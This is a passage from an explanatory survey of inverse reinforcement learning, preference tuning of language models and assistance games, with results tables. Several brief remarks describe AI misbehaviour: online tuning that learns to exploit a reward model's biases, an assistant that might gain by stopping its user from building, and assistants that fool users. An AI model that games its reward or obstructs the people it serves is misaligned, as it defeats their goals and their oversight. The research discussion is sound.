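Here D is the probability that the data came from the demonstrator, π is the learner's policy, and f is the function to be learned. If f can be any function of state and action, training ends with f equal to the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. This is a valid reward, but it transfers poorly because it only copies the demonstrator's behaviour. If the person in the kitchen sweeps a dirty floor 73 per cent of the time, f is −0.31 for sweeping and −1.31 for waiting. A soft-optimal planner with this reward sweeps 73 per cent of the time even after the broom wears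 out, because every state has a smoothed value of exactly zero whatever the dynamics.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h absorb potential shaping, which leaves g as the reward. If outcomes are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the dynamics meet a further condition, then g is provably the true reward plus a constant. In experiments, AIRL roughly matched GAIL when the dynamics stayed the same and did much better when they changed. Restricting the reward to states is a limitation because the reward then can't include the effort of sweeping, which is the person's reason to stop using a bad broom.

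### How copying errors grow

The usual argument for trial runs is that a copier's errors compound, because each error can take it further from the situations in its data. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that if a copier errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's states, and a bad step adds at most 1 to its loss, its loss over T steps can grow as fast as εT².

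If a car on a mountain road has probability ε of leaving the tarmac at each step and can't get back, the chance that it is off the road after t steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Over a journey of T steps, the expected number of steps off the road is about εT²/2 when εT is small.

A learner that makes trial runs can compare them with the demonstrator's. In 2021 Gokul Swamy and colleagues set out the guarantee this comparison makes possible. Suppose the learner's average reward per step on its own runs is within ε of the demonstrator's under every reward function in some class. If the true reward function belongs to that class, the learner's total reward over T steps falls short of the demonstrator's by at most εT.

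| Length of journey | Copier that errs once in 10,000 steps on familiar road: expected steps off the road | Learner whose own runs match to within 0.0001 per step: largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 steps | 48 | 0.1 |

When the journey is ten times as long, the copier's loss grows almost a hundredfold and the other learner's grows tenfold. But the two columns don't measure the same kind of error. The other learner may need a great many runs, some of them off the edge, to match the demonstrator to within 0.0001 per step, and the optimiser has to find such a policy. The copier's loss also doesn't always grow quadratically. If a car that drifts off the road always returns on the next step, the copier too loses only about 0.1 in 1,000 steps. Trial runs are most valuable when mistakes are hard to undo and the demonstrations contain no recoveries.

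### Cheaper practice

Many of those trial runs are wasted. For example, a learner that acts at random in the 30-room corridor almost never reaches the last room. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also by Swamy and colleagues, avoids this search by starting some of the learner's practice runs in states that the demonstrator visited. A learner that starts in the last room finds the right action there within a few tries and can then work back one room at a time.

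This needs a simulator, or a machine that someone can reset to a chosen state. It also brings back some of the copier's problem, because a learner that always starts from the demonstrator's states may not learn what to do after its own mistakes. Mixing these starts with ordinary ones is a compromise.

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) does not use resets. The learner trains on a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrator's recorded steps, so it sees good states early even if it can't yet reach them. The learner also tries only to do as well as the demonstrator, rather than find the best policy for every candidate reward, so it needs less exploration.

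### No trial runs at all

Nobody would let a half-trained policy practise on hospital patients. For such cases Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, replaced the environment with a learned model of it. Their learner has a set of expert demonstrations and a larger record of transitions, which may come from much worse behaviour. It works as follows:

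1. It trains several neural networks on the transitions. Each predicts the next state as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread.
2. It defines a penalty U(s, a) that grows with the widest spread any of the networks predicts.
3. It improves its policy a little inside the model, using the current reward minus the penalty.
4. It draws one expert trajectory from the data and generates one of its own in the model. It then changes the reward parameters to raise the reward along the first and lower it along the second.
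5. It repeats steps 3 and 4.

The fourth step is the "observed minus expected" rule of maximum entropy IRL, with a neural network in place of hand-chosen features. The penalty stops the policy from exploiting places where the model's predictions are unreliable. The learner makes only one policy update per reward update, so it avoids solving the whole decision problem for each reward update.

Zeng and colleagues also proved that the transitions only need to cover the states and actions that the expert visits. Their guarantee concerns how well the learned policy predicts the expert's actions, not whether the learned reward is the right one. It is therefore consistent with the result of Lazzati and colleagues, who showed that one can't tell from such data why a demonstrator rejected the alternatives.

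The table gives average scores on three simulated robots, with 5,000 expert demonstrations. The transitions came from a partly trained controller or from a mixture of that controller and an expert.

| Robot | Source of transitions | Zeng and colleagues | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE (imitation) | CLARE (offline IRL) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Partly trained | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
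| Hopper | Mixture | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah | Partly trained | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah | Mixture | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | Partly trained | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker2d | Mixture | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

The method scored clearly highest on two robots but never scored highest on Hopper. Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE used only the expert demonstrations, so part of the method's advantage over them comes from its extra data. Its scores also rise when the transitions include expert behaviour, as the coverage theorem would suggest. In a separate test, a reward learned from one dataset worked about as well when the researchers used it to label another. Both datasets came from the same robot with the same dynamics, so this doesn't show that the reward would still work if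 the dynamics changed.

Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different substitute for the trial runs that supply GAIL's classifier with examples of where the current policy would lead. They train a generator network to produce these examples from the fixed record, and train the classifier to distinguish them from the expert's. They train the policy with an existing offline method that assumes actions missing from the data have low value. They report better policies than earlier offline approaches on several simulated tasks.

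### Language models that learn from demonstrations

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The dynamics are known exactly, so the model doesn't have to learn them by trial. It also ordinarily can't delete a bad token. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) therefore doubt that the standard argument for interaction, that it teaches an agent to recover from mistakes, applies to text.

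Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict each next token of human-written answers, which is behaviour cloning. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead treats these answers as evidence about a reward and optimises whole sequences. Swamy and colleagues list it among several works in which more interactive training beat next-token prediction. However, they also studied SPIN, a popular method that treats the human answer as better than the model's own attempt. They proved that a simple version of SPIN changes the model, on average, in exactly the same way as behaviour cloning, because the model's own attempts contribute a term that averages to zero.

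People also reveal preferences when they correct a draft. In 2024 Ge Gao and colleagues built a writing assistant that learns from its user's edits. A language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edits, and the assistant looks up descriptions from similar past tasks before it writes the next draft. The description serves as the inferred reward, and the user can read and correct it. The users in the tests were language models, so the results don't show how informative real people's edits are.

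Researchers can also apply IRL to language models. Jared Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to avoid toxic text, then tried to reconstruct the reward used in that training from the models' outputs. The recovered rewards predicted human judgements of toxicity fairly well, but different rewards could explain the same outputs. An auditor using this method to look for a hidden objective would face the same ambiguity.

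### Why online tuning often wins with the same data

After copying, developers commonly tune a model on comparisons, in which a person has marked one of two replies as better. The standard assumption is that the person prefers reply 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the replies. This is the soft-optimal rule for a choice between two options.

Offline tuning fits the model directly to a fixed set of comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the fact that a soft-optimal model's reward can be inferred from its probabilities. With the scale set to 1, the reward of a reply is the logarithm of the factor by which tuning multiplied its probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If tuning doubles the probability of one reply and halves that of another, the implied rewards differ by log 4, which corresponds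 to an 80 per cent probability that the first is preferred.

In online tuning, developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons. The language model then writes new replies and learns from the scores the reward model gives them. No person looks at the new replies, and the reward model was trained on the old comparisons, so its scores can't contain any new information about what people want. A robot's trial run, by contrast, gives developers new facts about the world.

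Swamy and colleagues proved that the online and offline routes lead to the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent the same rewards and training finds the optimum. They then compared the routes on summarising forum posts, using the same data, starting model and training algorithm for both. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post and learned from the ones its reward model ranked best and worst. This version still won 10 to 12 percentage points more of its comparisons than the offline one, and the gap hardly changed with the size of the dataset.

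Extra training steps didn't explain the gap between online and offline tuning, since both took the same number. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online tuning barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. The online advantage also persisted when all the comparisons came from a single model, so a wider range of data wasn't essential. Separate reward models did judge replies more accurately, but the reason for their greater accuracy still needed explaining.

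The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model learns a simple rule from limited data, and online tuning then searches only among policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas offline tuning has to search among all policies. This applies the old argument for IRL over behaviour cloning to text. If the explanation is right, the gap between online and offline tuning should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Two tests support this. Online tuning gained at most about one point on two-word summaries, although such short summaries also leave any method less room to improve. It gained nothing when the score was the overlap with a reference summary, since a judge that knows the reference could write it out.

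Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that models tuned with methods like DPO judge replies badly because they rely on surface wording. Raising the implied reward of one reply may not raise that of a paraphrase, because the paraphrase uses different tokens. Separate reward models held up better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the replies, but not when they moved to mathematics or code. The researchers also challenged a related claim, that models tuned this way judge badly because they must also learn to write. They trained one to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It identified them with 99.3 per cent accuracy, against 98.0 per cent for a separate reward model, but never generated a correct one.

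The result removes one reason why DPO models might judge poorly, but it doesn't refute the broader hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues. In one way it fits that hypothesis, because a model can learn to rank answers almost perfectly and still be unable to produce a good one, so later training still has something to improve.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, distinguished the effect of the reward model from the effect of the new replies. Their offline method trains a separate preference model and uses its probabilities as softer labels for the original comparisons, without generating any replies. They used a large reward model in place of people's true preferences so that they could flip a known share of the labels.

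| Labels flipped | Offline DPO: average win rate | Offline DPO with softer labels | Iterative (online) DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 68% | 73% |
| 30% | 49% | 60% | 54% |
| 45% | 38% | 40% | 11% |

With clean labels, the softer labels closed half the gap, in 1.55 hours of training instead of 2.67. Zhang and colleagues call the result comparable to online tuning, but a gap of five points remains, which suggests that the new replies also matter. With very noisy labels, online tuning was by far the worst of the three methods. It kept picking the replies that a bad judge rated highest and lowest, and learned the judge's errors.

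Other work finds similar limits. In *CroCo* (2026), offline tuning improved a model by about 0.6 points on Danish tasks, while online tuning with an outside reward model left it within 0.2 points of its starting score. The paper attributes the online result to the model learning to exploit the reward model's biases. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also got better results offline when a weak model supplied the preferences, because the online replies were unlike the text the weak model had learned to judge. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes risks in both methods. Offline, fixed data can stop matching the model as it changes, and online, repeated scoring by the same AI annotator can lead to overfitting.

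Offline training may also be able to get the benefit without generating new replies at every step. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) regularly updated the reference copy against which the method measures changes, and limited the influence of tokens whose probability had shifted too far. On instruction-following, ordinary online tuning had 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of offline tuning, and these two changes closed the gap, provided the starting model was already fairly likely to write the offline replies. Liu and colleagues derive the changes from the way people misjudge probabilities, but the experiment does not show that this is why the changes work.

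According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), even successful online tuning mostly reshapes what a model already produces, because the model can get feedback only on replies it writes.

### Written values and trained judges

Developers write down what they want from a model as well as having it infer human values from comparisons. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It treats people's instructions as usually the clearest signal of what they value.

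The remaining inference happens in reward models, which rest on the same choice rule as much of IRL but use a different kind of evidence. An annotator who compares two replies answers a question that a developer chose, often under written guidelines. Natural behaviour enters mainly through the human text that models first learn to predict, and this training copies what people wrote without inferring what they were trying to achieve. Little in how developers now train their leading models resembles the household robot that watches its owner for a month and works out what to do.

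## From 2018: computing how an assistant should act

A household robot can't put off its chores until it has finished learning what its owner wants. In 2020 Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that a machine should treat learning and acting as one problem, as in an assistance game, instead of inferring the reward before it acts.

One of their examples is a robot that has to bake a pie while the person is busy. It doesn't know which filling the person wants, but every pie needs dough, so it should make the dough now and ask about the filling later. Suppose the dough takes 20 minutes, baking takes 40, and the person comes back after 20. This robot has the right pie ready after an hour. A robot that has to settle the reward before acting can either wait for the person and take 80 minutes, or guess among three fillings and be wrong two times in three.

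An assistant that finds the best policy can't do worse than one that learns first and acts later, because learning first and acting later is one of the policies it could choose. But in 2018 researchers could compute the best policy only for tiny games.

### Planning around someone who plans around the robot

A robot that doesn't know the reward has to plan over its beliefs about the reward as well as over states of the world. The person's actions shift those beliefs, so the robot must work out what it would conclude from each action the person might take and how it would respond. The person's behaviour also depends on what they expect the robot to conclude. A change in the robot's plan therefore changes how the person acts, so the robot can't treat the person as a part of the environment with fixed habits.

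Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had dealt with this by considering every rule that might turn the person's preferences into actions, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. Malik and colleagues noticed that most of this search is unnecessary. Planning works backwards from the last step. By the time the algorithm considers a plan σ, which consists of a robot action now and a follow-up to each thing the person might do, it already knows what every follow-up is worth under every reward. The person knows their own reward θ, so the algorithm can simply calculate their best action:

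W(σ; s, θ) = r(s; θ) + γ max Σ P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) W(σ(aᴴ); s′, θ)

W is the value of the plan, the maximum runs over the person's actions aᴴ, and σ(aᴴ) is the robot's follow-up to aᴴ. This leaves only the robot's actions to search, and Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. Replacing the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by the soft-optimal rule, extends the method to people who make mistakes, as long as the designer knows how their choices depend on the values.

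They tested it on a game in which a person and a robot prepare ingredients for a dish that only the person knows. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. An approximate version handled games with about 10¹⁰ states.

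In the optimal solutions, the person teaches the robot what they want, although nobody programmed them to. Suppose a sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, and a soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat. A person who acts as if alone may start a sandwich with meat or bread, and a soup with any of the three ingredients. If both dishes were equally likely, seeing the person start with bread would raise the probability of a sandwich only to 60 per cent. In the optimal solution, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Someone cooking alone would gain nothing by waiting, but here the robot can infer from it that the person wants a sandwich. Pairs that followed the optimal solution always made the right dish, whereas pairs in which the person acted as if alone and the robot interpreted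 them that way failed up to half the time.

### A ceiling on what one action can reveal

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac worked out how much a robot can learn from one action if it assumes that the person acts as if alone. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and have one more block each to place. A wide shape needs both blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Someone acting as if alone would start at the side for the wide shape, and would choose either place at random for the tall one. If b is the robot's prior probability for the wide shape, then after the person places a block at the side,

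P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 1/4 this is 0.4. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and adds the side block. A person who wants the wide shape therefore gets the tall one whatever they do. This happens whenever b is below 1/3. Having the robot assume the person is more competent doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that the person never errs.

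Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that expects to be taught. Its calculation has three steps:

1. It imagines a simple robot that interprets people as if they were alone and responds somewhat at random.
2. It works out what a person with each goal would do if they were dealing with that simple robot.
3. It interprets the real person's action as the choice of such a person.

Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. With b = 1/4 and a moderate amount of noise in the simple robot (β = 1), the person in the second step faces these average rewards:

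| What the person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

People who want the wide shape should therefore start at the side, and people who want the tall one should start on top. A robot that expects this takes a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the wide shape, and puts its own block at the side too. As the robot assumes the person is more reliable, its confidence that they want the wide shape approaches certainty, provided it gave that shape a prior probability above zero.

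The noise in the imagined robot is essential. If that robot always made its best guess, a person who wanted the wide shape would score 0 with either move, so neither move would convey any information. As the noise shrinks, the difference between the two moves' scores shrinks exponentially, so the real robot has to assume that the person is more and more reliable.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of strategies when every goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the reward. The paperclip example of 2016 does not meet these conditions, because the person gave up 0.02 in reward to be understood. When the conditions hold, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

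The robot relies on people actually teaching it. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan had already warned that a robot which expects teaching may be more sensitive to errors in its model of people, and the cooking simulations by Malik and colleagues support this. In a test with four recipes, the simulated person and robot made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time when the person taught, about 70 per cent when the person acted as if alone, and about 40 per cent when the person also made mistakes.

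Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, however accurate its model, and so gives them more control over the outcome. In the blocks example with b = 1/4, the robot that doesn't expect teaching always builds the tall shape, which is what people want 75 per cent of the time. The robot that expects teaching is always right with people who teach, but it is right only 62.5 per cent of the time with people who act as if alone, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. It does better on average if more than a third of people teach.

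The reply is stronger for control. Anyone who learns the convention can get either shape from the robot that expects teaching, while nobody can get the wide shape from the other robot. Whether ordinary users would learn such conventions is still uncertain. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary, and found signs that people do teach robots.

### When the person is still finding out

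A person can teach a robot only what they already know about their own preferences. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied people who have to try things to discover whether they like them. A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem with several options, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option each round, the robot carries out that option or another, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees the suggestions but never the rewards. The pair's regret is the total reward they lose by not choosing the best option every time.

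If the person already knows their tastes and only slips occasionally, the robot can choose whatever they have suggested most often. Its expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If the person is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose someone knows how much they like black tea and would usually prefer green, but the one cup of green tea they have tried was bad. They ask for black tea from then on, and the robot serves it forever. Chan and colleagues proved that the person and robot have a positive probability of getting stuck on the worse option in this way.

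Their remedy is for the robot to keep serving every tea, less and less often but without ever stopping. If the person most often asks for the tea with the best average so far, the pair eventually chooses the best tea almost every time. To do this, the robot has to override some of the person's requests, and it would have no reason to do so if it took each request as a settled preference.

A good learner isn't necessarily easy to help. One crude strategy is to repeat an option that has just given a reward and switch at random otherwise. On its own, this strategy keeps returning to bad options. But with rewards of 0 or 1, each suggestion reveals what the last reward was, so the robot can run the best available learning strategy as if it had seen the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the learner and robot together had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2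 for the best unassisted strategy.

The simulations also tested what happens when a robot has the wrong model of how a person learns. One simulated person chose the option with the best results so far 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random. A robot that modelled this correctly raised the total reward by 2.13. A robot that assumed the person already knew what they wanted lowered it by 3.95, and every other model of learning the researchers tried also lowered it. A designer would therefore need to know how people actually learn their preferences, but all the people in these tests were simulated.

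In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Lawrence Chan defended the work's central point but suggested that the setting may have been too simple to be interesting. The robot has to track its beliefs about the person's beliefs about the reward. The original paper handled this by training a neural network on simulated people, but did not show how to build human learning into a practical algorithm. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan adds that assistance games never became widely popular because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings.

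### Ten to the power of 400 possible houses

The best evidence against that judgement comes from *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). Its assistance game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier ones had fewer than 20. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which can hold one of ten block types (including air). Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each player can move, place a block or break one, which gives more than 20,000 actions, most of them impossible at any given moment. Both players receive a reward of 1 for a correct placement or removal and −1 for a wrong one.

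The plans come from a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft, with separate houses for training and testing. These houses have regularities, so an assistant can learn to guess the rest of a roof from its first few blocks. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues simplified the game by fixing a model of the person in advance. The assistant then faces an ordinary single-agent problem with hidden information, as Shah and colleagues had shown. This removes the circular dependence that Malik and colleagues had to handle, but the simulated person can't adapt their teaching to the assistant's beliefs.

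Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from rewards. The assistant it produced built almost nothing. An untrained assistant mostly places wrong blocks, so it first learns to leave blocks alone. After extensive tuning, the best version built only 7 per cent of the house. Some of that tuning rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

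AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible futures. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are correct, so the network learns to predict both. It has four outputs:

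- promising actions for the assistant;
- the total reward to expect from the current position;
- the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house;
- the person's next action.

Before each move, the program simulates many possible continuations:

1. It picks an assistant action that has scored well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried, giving preference to those the network recommends.
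2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions and works out the resulting position.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible plans.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a position that is new to the search, where the network estimates the reward still to come.
5. It uses the result to update the average score of every action along the way.

Suppose the network estimates a 70 per cent chance that a cell should contain stone. Placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At 40 per cent, the same move would lose 0.2 on average, so the assistant does better to wait until the person's actions reveal more. During training, the program plays many games, learns from the true plans and the simulated person's actual moves, and adjusts its recommended actions towards those the search ranked higher.

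With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's placing and breaking actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so extra computation during play doesn't explain its lead over PPO.

### Which model of the person to train with

The assistant practises with a simulated person, and the quality of that simulation limits how good the assistant can be. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person, using recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. Two models chose actions to maximise reward, and one of these, trained with PPO, approximated the soft-optimal rule. Three copied the recordings by behaviour cloning. The other three used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but stays close to what the cloned model would do. The table includes the cloning and piKL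 models that used all the recordings. A lower prediction error means the model gave real people's actions a higher probability.

| Model of the person | Prediction error, people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly soft-optimal) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
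| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built far too fast and predicted people badly. Behaviour cloning predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it finished too little of the house. The piKL model came close to people on both measures, and the piKL models produced the assistants that worked best across all eight simulated people. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models worked worst. This is evidence against using the soft-optimal rule to model people in long tasks, even though the people here had a clear goal.

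For their main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues copied two stages of language model training. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a simulated builder's moves without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. The "fine-tuned" assistant then learned to imitate recordings of an expert human helper, and the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to give it a fair chance. The table gives results with the piKL model acting as the person.

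| Assistant | House finished | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then did a practice round and each built the same house four times, once alone and once each with the fine-tuned assistant, AssistanceZero and an expert human helper. The order varied, and they weren't told which helper was which. On average, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

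The study shows that a large assistance game is solvable and that the solution helps real people. It doesn't show how the approach compares with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it is meant to replace. Laidlaw and colleagues left that method out because a human judge can hardly tell whether a single step to the left was useful. The task also avoids some of the hardest parts of value inference. The plan was on the screen, so nobody had to work out what they wanted, and the training program could compare every block with the true plan.

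For chatbots, they suggest a game in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and would gain less by fooling the user, since the judgment depends on the task itself. They haven't tested the idea, and its success would depend on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

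### Guarantees over many rounds

There is no proof that AssistanceZero comes close to the best possible assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees for a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the person has one of N possible preferences, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, then responds. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

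They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight:

regret = α × (best total in hindsight) − (actual total)

The fraction α is there because finding the best pair of strategies is too hard. With 10 preferences and five actions on each side, there are already 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs.

Suppose a person can make only three gestures, and a robot can cook 20 dishes. The robot can respond to each gesture with one dish, so its best strategy is to choose the three dishes that together satisfy the most preferences. This is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best answer, about 63 per cent, is NP-hard. An efficient learning algorithm that exceeded this fraction in every assistance game would yield a fast randomised algorithm that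 exceeded it for maximum coverage. That would imply RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most theorists doubt this.

The fraction is achievable because extra responses have diminishing returns. A fourth dish satisfies fewer new preferences than it would have as the first. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this property to learn a good pair of strategies without listing every possible strategy.

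The person and the assistant also have to coordinate without a common controller. In the proposed scheme, the person uses the preferences so far to compute a good pair of strategies and follows their half of it, changing it only about √T times. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each action the person might take and has to adapt after every change. The loss from adapting grows as the square root of the product of T and the number of changes, so it grows as √(T × √T) = T^(3/4).

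If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the person can communicate each new strategy through a sequence of actions. The assistant then does not have to work it out by trial and error, and the regret grows only as T^(1/2), the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss per round is 0.01 with the code and 0.1 without it, measured against 63 per cent of the best total.

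Unlike the robot in the assistive bandit, this assistant also sees the reward that the pair receives after each round, so it can learn which responses work without a model of how people choose. In a real household, somebody would have to supply the reward value, and the robot would have to interpret any report from the person. The person must also run a demanding algorithm, so the theorem applies more to two well-designed programs than to a robot and its owner.

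The guarantees require that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the pair does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, regret can grow in proportion to T whatever algorithms the two sides use. With two signals and three possible preferences, the loss can be at least a sixth of a point in every round. People's tastes needn't change in the most damaging way, but the guarantees don't cover someone whose preferences shift in response to what the assistant does.
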